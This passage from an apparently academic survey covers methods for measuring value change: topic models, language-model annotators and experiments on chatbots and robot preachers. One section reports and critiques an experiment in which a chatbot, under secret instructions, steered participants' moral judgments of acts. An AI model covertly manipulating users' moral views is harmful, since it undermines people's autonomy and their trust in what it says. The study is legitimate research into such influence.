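The researcher first chooses a corpus, the collection of texts to analyse. It has to suit the question, since policy documents and engineering papers may contain different values, and be large enough for the model to learn which words belong together. To study nuclear energy, de Wildt and colleagues used the titles, keywords and abstracts of 21,731 articles from Scopus, a database of scientific publications.

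The next choice is the number of topics. Solar energy may be a single topic in a model with few topics, but a larger number may split it into solar heating, photovoltaics and so on, and may split a value such as safety into several conceptions. The team compared models by total correlation, a statistic that roughly measures how well the topics account for words occurring together, and chose 275 topics.

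Without guidance, a topic model finds the most prominent themes in the corpus, which may not include any values. The researcher can steer it with anchor words, which specify what a topic should be about. When the team used only "sustainability", the topic also included words such as "economics" and "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" seemed to help, but it tied the topic to one way of being sustainable, generating green electricity.

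To check for this, they searched for articles that contained words such as "sustainable" but were left out of the topic by the model, and found 293. In one of them, sustainability meant managing resources responsibly. They then dropped "renewable energy" and used near-synonyms of the value itself: "sustainability", "sustainable", "renewable", "durability" and "durable". After that, the model left out no articles that mentioned "sustainability", "sustainable" or "renewable".

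This check is itself a keyword search, so it can't find missed articles that discuss sustainability without using the keywords, which are the kind the method is meant to catch. To estimate how many of these the method misses, people would have to read a random sample of the articles it left out. They would also need to read a sample of the articles it included, to find any that don't belong.

### Five tests on writing about energy

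The team tried the method on each of the five types of value change in van de Poel's taxonomy. For each value, they measured the percentage of each year's articles that addressed it.

| Type of change | What the team expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New value | Sustainability emerged in energy policy in the 1980s | It appeared in the 1970s and is now in over 40% of articles |
| Relevance | Efficiency and cost matter first for a new technology, and moral values later | Mostly so, with justice appearing only in the 2010s |
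| Priority | Changed priorities affect how quickly nuclear power spreads | Safety overtook economic viability after the late 1980s, and fewer new reactors followed from the 1990s |
| Meaning | People increasingly understand privacy in terms of information | Privacy of communications grew, but other conceptions remained |
| Specification | Engineers respecify nuclear safety over time | Passive safety emerged in the late 1980s alongside older approaches |

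The result for sustainability is the strongest case for the method. Authors did not use the word "sustainability" until the late 1980s, so a keyword search would have dated the value about a decade too late. But the earlier date depends on what we count as sustainability. Before then, authors used other words, such as "renewable", and after the oil crisis of 1973 a government might have wanted renewable energy mainly to import less oil, which would be a concern for security.

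There were also few articles in those years, and in a year with only ten, a single article makes up 10% of the total. The team smoothed its curves to make them easier to read, which spreads any rise over the neighbouring years and can make it seem to start a little early. The articles from the 1970s would be worth reading, since there are probably few enough for a person to read them all.

Efficiency and economic viability almost always appeared in the articles before safety, security and justice. If that reflects how engineers work, designers make their early decisions when moral values get the least attention. Coal was a partial exception, perhaps because it was already an old technology when the earliest articles were published. But justice began to appear at about the same time for most technologies, regardless of their age. De Wildt and colleagues suggest that this attention to justice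 may have come from society at large rather than from the technologies maturing.

The data on nuclear power show that the trends coincided, but not that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made safety more important, or that concern about safety stopped countries from building reactors. Some historical work suggests that new reactor projects in the United States had stopped before safety became the main concern. More articles about safety may also mean that engineers had found more ways to improve it, rather than that they cared about it more.

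In the last two tests, several understandings of the same value coexisted, and none replaced the others. Nuclear engineers, for example, distinguish active safety, which needs an operator or an electrical system to shut the reactor down, from passive safety, which relies on forces such as gravity. Many articles mention active safety only to argue that passive safety is better. The model still counts these articles as addressing active safety, so a specification can look popular because many articles criticise it.

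De Wildt and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They add that academic papers reflect what researchers write about, which may differ from what policymakers do or the public wants, and that whoever chooses the anchor words relies on their own understanding of the value. They recommend starting with a specific hypothesis and using qualitative sources to choose between explanations.

Used that way, the method could help us study the milking robots. A topic model of farming journals from the 1980s onwards might show whether anyone wrote about a cow's freedom to choose her milking times before robots made it possible. If the idea first appeared in manufacturers' advertisements, we could learn that this way but not from interviews with robot owners. We still wouldn't know what farmers thought, because most of them don't write for journals.

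### ValueMonitor

Building such a model takes programming skill, so de Wildt and van de Poel turned the method into a tool called ValueMonitor. TU Delft's *ValueMonitor, a tool for empirical investigations of values and value change* (2023) describes a March 2023 workshop where the university presented the tool as an easy way to find neglected moral issues or to map research on a value. The developers hoped that policymakers would use it to see which values people associate with a technology, and that designers would use it to prepare for interviews with stakeholders.

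ValueMonitor was still a pilot in December 2023, when Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum interviewed de Wildt for *How to better understand value change?* (2023). It covered only Dutch news articles from a fairly short period, and users had to request a login. De Wildt wanted to add scientific articles and policy documents, let people upload their own texts, and find a business case to fund this work. But the European research project behind the tool was ending, and de Wildt was about to leave for Yaghma to develop similar tools for the public and private sectors.

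De Wildt and van de Poel (2023) released version 1 of the code, *ValueMonitor software*, under an open licence the day after the interview appeared. Anyone who can program can therefore adapt it, but a busy designer would need a regularly updated service, which the release does not provide.

De Wildt also noticed that scientific papers discuss privacy more positively than the news does, and wondered whether Twitter mostly shows conflicts between values rather than the values people share. So if a corpus shifts over time from mostly scientific papers to mostly news, the public may seem to have grown more anxious about privacy when only the mix of sources has changed.

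### Language models as annotators

A researcher can now ask a language model which values a text expresses. De Wildt had decided against ChatGPT because it was slow and expensive for a large collection of news that grows every day. Using the language model for only part of the work can reduce this problem. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, analysed about 7.5 million public posts by filtering out spam and impersonal messages, selecting posts likely to be relevant, and combining a language model's annotations with a separate classifier.

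*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 20 models annotate texts with values. The models had to pick the value expressed most clearly in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. Their first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right answer was among their top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right with its first choice.

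About half of the mistakes were between neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle. Some went mainly in one direction. For example, the models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for everyone's welfare, and for nature) as benevolence (concern for people close to you), but made the opposite mistake only 2.9% of the time. They could therefore label a demand for equal access as a story about kindness. Overall, the models' labels made the texts look more open to change and less conservative than they were.

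The "right" answers may not be fully reliable. Two AI models chose them, and the team kept only texts on which both agreed, so the test texts were probably easier to label than ordinary text. Two people then labelled each text independently. At least one of them agreed with the AI models' answer for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. The models received the names of the values without definitions, while the human annotators had a guide.

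People disagree even more about which values social media posts express. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, collected 32,370 ratings of 5,211 posts from 1,079 Americans. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for equality, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Some saw a reminder to be humble when judging others, and both this reading and the opposite one are reasonable.

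An off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with these people even less than they agreed with each other. Epstein and colleagues then trained a model on the ratings and adjusted it to each person using a few of that person's answers. People agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with each other. To track a society's values over time, though, we probably want the typical reading of a post rather than each person's own. The typical reading is less useful if the readers who matter are a small group, such as nurses, who notice things in a colleague's account that other people miss.

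### Conversations with Claude

Chatbot logs are a newer kind of corpus. For *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude models then listed the values expressed in them, 3,307 by the AI and 2,483 by the human users.

The two lists aren't comparable. The researchers left out unstated human values to protect users' privacy, but they counted a value for Claude even if its answer only implied it. As a result, they counted an average of four values per conversation for Claude and about one and a half for the human, but this difference doesn't show which side had more values.

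Many of the human values are also not values in the psychologists' sense of lasting beliefs about what is good. For example, in another set of chatbot logs, a user wanted a shorter product title for an artificial pudding, and the method recorded "clarity, conciseness, efficiency", which are qualities of a good title. The most common human value, authenticity, appeared in 3.8% of conversations, most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or career materials. Some of these people may care deeply about being authentic, but others may just want a cover letter that sounds natural.

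Six reviewers checked the results for 80 conversations and accepted them in 98.8% of cases for AI values and 93.8% for human values. The reviewers saw the model's answers while judging them, so these figures may be higher than if they had listed the values independently. The researchers didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with each other, and they acknowledge that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in its own answers.

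The wording of the instructions made a larger difference. When the prompt asked only for stated human values, Claude found some in 45.1% of the conversations. When another prompt asked how Claude had responded to the user's values, including strongly implied ones, it found some in 64.3%. If Anthropic had used the first prompt one year and the second the next, people would have appeared to express values much more often in the second year.

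People's choice of chatbot can have a similar effect. By the second prompt, human values were absent from 37.2% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19.1% of those with Claude 3 Opus. The researchers think this is probably because people used Opus more for writing that involves values, such as academic papers and fiction. If many users switched from Sonnet to Opus for that kind of writing, more human values would appear in the logs even though nobody's values had changed. The researchers could see only aggregated results, so they couldn't follow the same users over time to check.

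### When the annotator changes

A little algebra shows how far a new annotator can mislead. Suppose that a share *p* of the texts really express a value. The annotator detects a share *s* of those texts and wrongly finds the value in a share *f* of the others. The measured share is then

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 30% of nurses' letters to a professional journal express concern for human contact, both in 2020 and in 2026. A researcher labels the 2020 letters with a model that detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so the measured share is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 31%. For the 2026 letters, the researcher uses a model that detects 95% but wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so the measured share is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 49.5%. The increase comes entirely from the change of model, but the researcher could conclude that nurses now care far more about human contact, perhaps because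 robots have arrived.

The numbers are invented, but real models can differ by this much. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9% of these morals, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in 4.8%. The two models ranked the values in a similar order, so changing the annotator would affect a study of priorities less than it would affect a count of how often people express any value.

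Switching between some models can distort even the measured priorities among values. In the Russian test, SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the texts about hedonism (pleasure) as stimulation (novelty and excitement). Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse mistake on 66% of the texts about stimulation. A researcher who switched from SOLAR to Granite would see a shift from stimulation to hedonism even if the values in the texts had not changed.

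Such errors can easily change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. The most capable models they tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Most of the wrong conclusions came from missing a real difference rather than finding a false one. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real differences by choosing among models and slightly different prompts. Today's models are better, but Baumann and colleagues found that even very accurate annotators could lead to wrong conclusions, especially when a result was near the threshold of statistical significance.

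One precaution is to label all the texts, old and new, with the same model and prompt. This is easier with a model whose weights the researcher can download, since a company may withdraw a model it hosts before the study is repeated. The same model may still make different mistakes on texts from different periods. For example, a model trained mostly on recent writing might label every mention of renewable energy in a 1975 text as concern for the planet.

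It is therefore better if people also label a random sample from each period. The researcher can then estimate *s* and *f* separately for each one and solve the equation for the true share:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With the invented figures, this gives 30% for both years. The estimates are uncertain, so a researcher with a small sample may be unable to detect a modest change. Using the human labels alone is sometimes wiser. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without correction.

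### Texts that AI wrote

Even a perfect annotator can't measure people's values if those people no longer write the texts. Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini write morals for the same stories. When GPT-4o annotated the morals, it found at least one of Schwartz's values in 64.1% of the human ones and 97.4% of the AI-written ones. The AI-written morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than the human ones did, and rarer values such as power and hedonism less often.

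Suppose a corpus contained only human writing in 2020, but AI wrote 30% of it in 2026. At rates of 64.1% for human texts and 97.4% for AI texts, the share of texts expressing a value would rise from 64.1% to about 74% (0.7 × 64.1 + 0.3 × 97.4). The writers would also seem to have become more alike, and more concerned with safety and kindness.

AI can have this effect even when a person starts the text. Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha in which language models rewrote people's constructive comments on homophobic and Islamophobic discussions. Human annotators found fewer conservative values in the rewritten comments, and more benevolence and universalism. Someone who reads the new version and posts it may agree with every word, so it is some evidence of what they value. But they might equally have posted it because the grammar was better.

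Filtering out AI-written text is difficult. Wu and Piper asked their participants not to use AI, but still replaced about 12% of the answers because they were suspiciously similar to AI output. Some of those answers may have been human, since people also write statements like "jealousy destroys lives" without AI. Replacing them could have made human answers look more different from AI writing than they are.

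This problem could be particularly bad in workplaces where AI takes over the paperwork as well as some of the work itself. If software drafts a care home's daily notes, the notes may mention residents' dignity every day, whatever the carers think about it. A researcher comparing those notes with handwritten ones from ten years earlier might conclude that the home had become more respectful. Recordings of carers talking to each other would be better evidence, if the carers agreed to be recorded.

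## Measuring value change with experiments

Surveys and texts can show that values changed after a machine arrived, but the people who got the machine may already have differed from everyone else. Random assignment addresses this problem: if a researcher tosses a coin to decide which carers work with a lifting robot, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. A later difference between them comes from the robot or from chance, and the researcher can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

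Experiments on values are short, often taking less than an hour, so they can't reproduce the experience of working with a robot for ten years. The main difficulty is working out what a quick change in someone's answers implies about a slow change in their values.

### Changing values on purpose

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments in which psychologists tried to change people's values. All were based on Schwartz's theory of values, and most were done with university students. In one, students spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling a time when they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade people that kindness matters. Afterwards they rated concern for others about half a standard deviation higher (*d* = 0.53). In another, students in China looked at ten pictures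 of either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised the importance of personal values such as achievement (*d* = 0.40), and the Chinese pictures raised the importance of social values such as tradition (*d* = 0.43).

Such results can reflect either temporary activation or lasting change. In temporary activation, a picture or a song may bring a value to mind because the two are linked in memory. Someone who fills in a questionnaire at that moment will rate the value higher than they would have the day before, but the effect soon wears off. For a lasting change, people have to reorganise how they think about what matters, and Russo and colleagues think this usually takes gradual and repeated experience.

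Only two of the 25 experiments checked whether the change had lasted. One repeated the kindness exercise with 58 students and still found an effect after four weeks (*d* = 0.43). In the other, Japanese participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value. Their ratings rose immediately, but three months later only those for protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. Russo and colleagues suspect that political debate in Japan at the time helped keep some of these ratings high.

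In the longest experiment, four people lived for 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated a space mission. By the end, they valued power less and benevolence more, with benevolence rising by about two standard deviations. Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that adapting to a new way of life changes values more than any short exercise does. That is plausible and would matter a great deal for workplaces that automate, but the study had only four participants and no control group.

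The 25 experiments may also make values look easier to change than they are. Nearly all reported a significant effect, although many were small. If each had a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, which is about right for the first kindness experiment, we would expect seven or eight to miss it. Some failures probably went unpublished, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge. Students who have just written an essay praising kindness can also easily guess which answers the researcher wants.

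### A chatbot that recommends nothing

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported an experiment in which nobody was trying to change anyone's values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for three people with real dilemmas taken from Reddit. One had been offered a better job in another city, but had a partner who liked the city they lived in. Another was 18 and wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for money and to care for a younger sibling.

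After each piece of advice, participants filled in a different third of the PVQ-RR questionnaire, so they could not repeat earlier answers. Each third had 19 items, one for each value. In a preliminary test with 100 people, scores from each third correlated at 0.88 or more with scores from the full questionnaire.

The groups differed only in how they prepared for the second dilemma. Fifty people discussed it with ChatGPT, fifty with Claude and fifty with Gemini, for five messages or ten minutes. The researchers told each chatbot to act as a "thinking partner", without naming any values or recommending what to do. The other fifty read a fixed, AI-written text about the dilemma in the same on-screen window. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

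Rahman and colleagues measured "personal focus", which is how highly people rated openness to change and self-enhancement compared with conservation and self-transcendence. Between the first and second dilemmas, it rose more among chatbot users than among those who read the fixed text, by 0.43 scale points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). So a conversation with no persuasive aim had about as much effect as the cultural pictures. After the third dilemma, the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

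Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants' raw ratings of self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, hardly fell. Its centred score fell because they rated the questionnaire's items higher overall.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots lean towards the individualistic values of rich Western countries, and that participants picked up those values. The experiment can't confirm this. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read, and they had to think of things to type. All three dilemmas also came from the person whose own ambitions were at stake. Talking the problem over may have drawn participants to that person's side, and a conversation with a human friend might have done the same. Researchers could test this by using the stepfather's letter instead of the stepson's.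 They would also need to score which option the advice favoured. Rahman and colleagues did not do this, so we don't know whether the shift affected what anyone recommended.

The near-zero differences overstate the return to normal. About a third of the gap closed because personal focus rose among the people who had only read the text. Everyone finished slightly more focused on personal values than they had started, perhaps because advising ambitious people itself has that effect.

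The timing of a workplace survey can affect its results. If nurses fill in a questionnaire straight after using a chatbot, the hospital may record a change of a third of a point that would have disappeared by the end of their shift. It would be safer to survey them at the start of the day, and on more than one day.

### A chatbot with an aim

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found an effect that seemed to last much longer. They described eight mildly immoral acts to 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

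They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. If a participant had rated the act above 5, it brought up excuses, such as the pressure on the person who committed the act. If the rating was below 5, it brought up points such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, the chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts again about two weeks later.

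| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These raw averages are a better guide than the effect sizes. For the stricter ratings at follow-up, the paper's abstract gives *d* = 2.069 and its main text gives 2.269. Dividing the rise of 1.48 points by the typical spread of ratings on the two dates gives about 0.95, which is still large but less than half of either reported figure. Teng and colleagues also describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

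### Regression to the mean

The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Somebody who gives the manager a 9 may mean it, or may have been in a bad mood or pressed the wrong key. A second rating will probably be closer to average, because the same accident is unlikely to happen twice.

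Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look convincingly like social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, a computer chose a fictitious rating by other students, sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the participant's own. Participants were told only that this rating was hidden in a black box, and they never saw it. Half an hour later they rated the faces again, and in the standard analysis their ratings had moved significantly towards the hidden ones. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings.

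If ratings have the same average and spread on both occasions, the expected second rating is

$$E(y_2)=\mu+r\,(y_1-\mu)$$

where *y*₁ is the first rating, μ is the average rating and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. In the Hong Kong experiment, first ratings averaged about 6. Suppose that without any persuasion, ratings two weeks apart would correlate at 0.7 (an invented figure). Ratings that started at 3.19 would then rise to about 4.03, and ratings that started at 7.48 would fall to about 7.04. Regression would explain more than half of each shift.

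The unrelated conversations are only a limited check on this. The average rating in that condition started at 5.58 and hardly changed, but it combined high and low ratings. High ratings could have drifted down and low ones up without moving the average much.

Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Five minutes later, the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly, but neither group of control ratings had. This is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

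The evidence from two weeks later is weaker. By then the high control ratings had also fallen significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings had narrowed. The persuaded ratings were still above average, so they should have drifted down too. If they did not, the persuasion may have been wearing off while regression offset the rise in ratings. Checking this would require comparing the whole change, from the first rating to the last, with the change in control ratings that started at a similar level. The supplement compares only the first rating with the second and the second with the third.

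Some of the effect may well be real. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) used a control group in the kind of experiment Yu and Chen had criticised, and found both real social influence and a statistical distortion. The simplest remedy for the chatbot experiment would be to choose the direction by coin toss, regardless of the first rating. Regression toward the mean would then be the same in both groups, and any difference between them would be due to the chatbot.

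A second control, in which participants discuss the act with a neutral chatbot, would also help. Participants either heard arguments about the act or chatted about cats, but simply thinking about the act for five minutes might moderate an extreme view without any persuasion.

### Why one effect faded and the other seemed to last

Rahman and colleagues measured priorities among broad values, while Teng and colleagues measured judgments of particular acts. People's judgment of an act can change while their values stay the same. For example, a participant may care about fairness as much as before, but now think that the manager was probably under pressure from the family. The punishment ratings support this reading. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people judged the acts less immoral but did not significantly reduce the punishment they wanted. The phrase "lasting changes in human moral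 values" in the title of Teng and colleagues' paper is therefore stronger than their measurements justify.

The conversations also differed in that the persuasive chatbot gave people reasons for one side, which they could remember and use again. The thinking partner may have made ambition more prominent in people's minds for a few minutes, but it didn't give them a conclusion to remember.

Finally, participants in Hong Kong rated the same eight acts every time. Reading about the manager again could remind them of the chatbot's arguments or of their previous rating. The Americans were given a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, with nothing to remind them of the conversation.

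The experiments differ in all these respects, so we can't tell which differences matter. A single experiment could separate their effects by randomly assigning people to a neutral or a persuasive chatbot. It would then ask them for verdicts on old and new cases and give them a values questionnaire, after an hour and again after two weeks. If people who had heard excuses for the manager also became more lenient about a headteacher who favours a friend, something broader than one verdict would have changed. If they also ranked fairness lower on the questionnaire, we could reasonably call this a change in values.

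### Robot preachers

In both experiments, the chatbot joined an activity that the participants still carried out themselves. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied machines that took over a human role. The study complements their surveys on automation and religious decline because people met the machine in the place of worship itself. One machine was Mindar, a robot that has preached at the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto since 2019.

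| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist temple in Kyoto, 398 visitors | People leaving Mindar's sermon or a human preacher's | 68% donated after the robot's sermon and 80% after the human's |
| Taoist temple in Singapore, 239 visitors | The same sermon from a robot on some days and a human on others | Donations were about 27% lower with the robot |
| Online, 274 Christians | The same written sermon, presented as the work of an AI program or a preacher | Religious commitment averaged 5.41 out of 10 for AI and 6.41 for the preacher |

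The Kyoto visitors chose which building to enter. Only 39% of those who saw Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who saw the human preacher. The sermons also differed, since Mindar's came with special effects. The gap in donations remained after Jackson and colleagues adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

The Singapore experiment is stronger, because the researchers randomly chose which days would have the robot, and both preachers read from the same chapters of the *Tao Te Ching*. Visitors who heard the robot were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message. However, the researchers randomised days but analysed the visitors as if each had been assigned separately. People who came on the same day shared the weather and staff, so the 239 visitors provide less information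 than 239 individually assigned visitors would.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *m* people come each day and their answers have a correlation of ρ within a day, the sample is worth its size divided by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The experiment lasted two weeks, so there were about 17 participants a day. With a modest correlation of 0.05 (again invented), the divisor is 1.8, and the 239 visitors count as about 133 independent ones. The difference in donations would still be significant, but the difference in willingness to pass on the message, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), probably would not.

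In the online experiment, participants only imagined hearing the sermon at their own church. The difference was larger when they rated their commitment first (1.46 points) than when they rated the author's credibility first (0.44 points), although this contrast could be due to chance.

Together, the three studies are fairly good evidence that people respond less warmly to a sermon when a machine replaces the preacher. Jackson and colleagues explain this by credibility. A monk who gives up comforts for the faith shows that he believes in it, while a robot has nothing to give up. In Singapore, visitors who heard the robot also thought less of the temple, so they may have valued Taoism as much as before but decided that this temple was a poor place to give money. Jackson and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's moral values changed, and they measured commitment only once, straight after a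 sermon that many people must have found novel.

They also studied the congregation, not the preachers. Someone who writes a sermon every week has to work out what a text means and what the people in the room need to hear. If there are internal goods in preaching, many of them belong to the preacher, and an experiment on donations can't detect their loss.

### How to test displacement itself

To find out whether displacement changes values, researchers would have to randomise who loses part of their work to a machine. Few employers would agree to withhold a useful machine permanently for research, but many introduce machines a few sites at a time anyway and could let a lottery decide the order.

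Suppose a company plans to put lifting robots in all twelve of its care homes. Every six months, three homes chosen by lot get the robots. Researchers survey the carers in all twelve homes before the first delivery and every six months after that. At each date, they compare homes that have robots with homes still waiting. The order is random, so the keenest managers can't choose to go first. All the homes answer on the same dates, so a pay dispute or a pandemic that affects the whole company won't look like an effect of the robots.

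The Singapore temple came close to this, but it switched between preachers from day to day. In a care home the robot would stay, so carers could get over its novelty, change their routines and perhaps lose some skill. The comparison would still end after eighteen months, when the last three homes got their robots. Because the company randomised homes and not carers, twelve homes would be a small sample however many people worked in them.

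Comparing homes with and without robots also can't isolate the effect of losing the lifting, because carers with a robot also gain a new device, extra training and the attention of researchers. It would help to give some homes an exoskeleton such as HAL, which is just as new but leaves the lifting to the carer. If carers came to value physical contact less in the robot homes but not in the exoskeleton homes, the loss of the task would be the likely reason.

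To separate temporary activation from lasting change, the researchers could survey carers on their days off as well as at work, and ask about new situations as well as familiar ones. They could also remove the robots from a few randomly chosen homes for a month. If carers' answers immediately returned to what they were before the robots arrived, the robots had probably affected what came to mind at work. If carers no longer wanted to lift by hand, or had lost confidence in doing it, the change would be more lasting. The homes would need to plan the removal carefully, since carers who are out of practice could hurt themselves or a resident.

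Even this would not cover ten years, but a lottery for something scarce might. If a government subsidised milking robots and more farmers applied than it could fund, it could draw lots, and some of the losers might go without a robot for many years. Researchers could then interview winners and losers a decade later, including those who had given up farming. They would learn only about farmers who wanted a robot, and some losers would buy one with their own money, which would make the two groups more alike. But the winners and losers would have started with the same values on average, which the existing interviews with robot owners cannot guarantee.

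## Designing systems for values that may change

A manufacturer that has to finish its lifting robot this year can't wait for the results of a ten-year experiment. It can't know whether care homes in 2036 will put more weight on safety or on human contact, or will want something that nobody has listed yet. Van de Poel suggested three features that make this uncertainty easier to manage: adaptability, flexibility and robustness.

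### Adaptability, flexibility and robustness

People can change the parts or settings of an adaptable technology after they start using it. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) gives the example of modular buildings, which owners can rearrange for purposes the architect didn't foresee. Modules usually cost more, and people who can add protections can often remove them too. For example, a software update can slow the robot down for residents' comfort, but a later update can shorten its spoken warning to save staff time.

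People can use a flexible technology in different ways without altering it. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) mentions a thermostat that people can adjust by hand. Households that come to care about sustainability can turn the heat down, but those that stop caring can turn it up, so flexibility does little to protect a value that people ought to keep.

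A value-robust design serves the relevant values acceptably even if people later rank, understand or specify them differently. It may serve today's priorities slightly less well than a design made only for those priorities. Designers also have to anticipate the alternative priorities, so robustness is little help with a value nobody has imagined.

Van der Weij and colleagues describe a robust design both as "good enough" under different sets of values and as the one that scores best on average. These two criteria can rank designs differently. Suppose the care home choosing between a robot and a nurse-guided lift thinks the weight it gives safety could turn out to be 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. With the scores invented earlier, both designs average 0.625, but the robot's score could be as low as 0.52, while the nurse-guided lift's never falls below 0.61. A home that can't easily replace its equipment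 should probably care more about the worst case.

| | Lifting robot | Trained model that advises carers | Care home's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Technicians can replace the arms or the software | Developers can retrain it or rewrite its instructions | Staff and residents can amend them |
| Flexibility | It can lift alone or let a carer steer | Carers can ask it for questions instead of answers | Carers can use their judgement within them |
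| Robustness | It is acceptable whether safety or contact comes first | It behaves acceptably towards users with different values | People with different priorities can accept them |
| Typical cost | Extra parts, weight and safety tests | Side effects of retraining, and more testing | Slower decisions, and less predictable treatment |

A technician can replace a robot's sling without affecting its brakes. Retraining a model may be quicker than rebuilding a robot, but it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. A care home can change a rule in an afternoon, but it may no longer have the staff to follow the new one.

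### Imagining how values might change

Designers can prepare better if they have some idea of what may change. One way to anticipate changes is to write a techno-ethical scenario, a story about how a technology and people's morality might develop together. The writer describes current moral views, then imagines what controversies the technology could cause and how people might settle them.

A scenario for the lifting robot could start in a care home where carers think respect requires lifting residents by hand. Once the robots arrive, a resident who insists on a human carer seems to be asking someone to risk a back injury. The home might settle the argument by charging extra for human lifting as a luxury, or by giving every resident a right to it once a day. A designer who anticipated the second outcome would make sure that a carer could take over the controls.

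TU Delft uses the self-driving car as an example. If people own their cars and remain in control, responsibility for accidents may become more important. If driverless cars become a form of public transport, people may care less about individual control and more about whether everyone can get a ride. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded project on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, presented scenarios to experts and held workshops where citizens played a game.

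Designers can imagine many ways values might change, so they need to decide which deserve attention. *Future value change* recommends looking for "realistic possibilities", drawing more on the history of moral change, and focusing on those that carry serious moral risks. History is a useful check on imagined scenarios, but it has few examples of machines taking over as many skilled activities as AI now might.

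### A small cross-impact matrix

A story can also contradict itself without the writer noticing. The cross-impact balances method, which de Wildt and Schweizer applied to values in *Exploring value change* (2022), checks for this. The modeller lists the factors and the states each could be in. The modeller then scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3, and a program looks for combinations of states that support each other.

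Here is an invented matrix for a care home. A positive number favours the state named first in the column heading, and a negative number favours the other. (A full matrix scores each state separately.)

| If this is the case | Robot does some lifts, not all | Carers keep their skill, not lose it | Human contact has high importance, not low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does some lifts | – | +2 | +1 |
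| Robot does all lifts | – | −3 | −1 |
| Carers keep their skill | +1 | – | +1 |
| Carers lose their skill | −2 | – | −2 |
| Contact has high importance | +1 | +1 | – |
| Contact has low importance | 0 | 0 | – |

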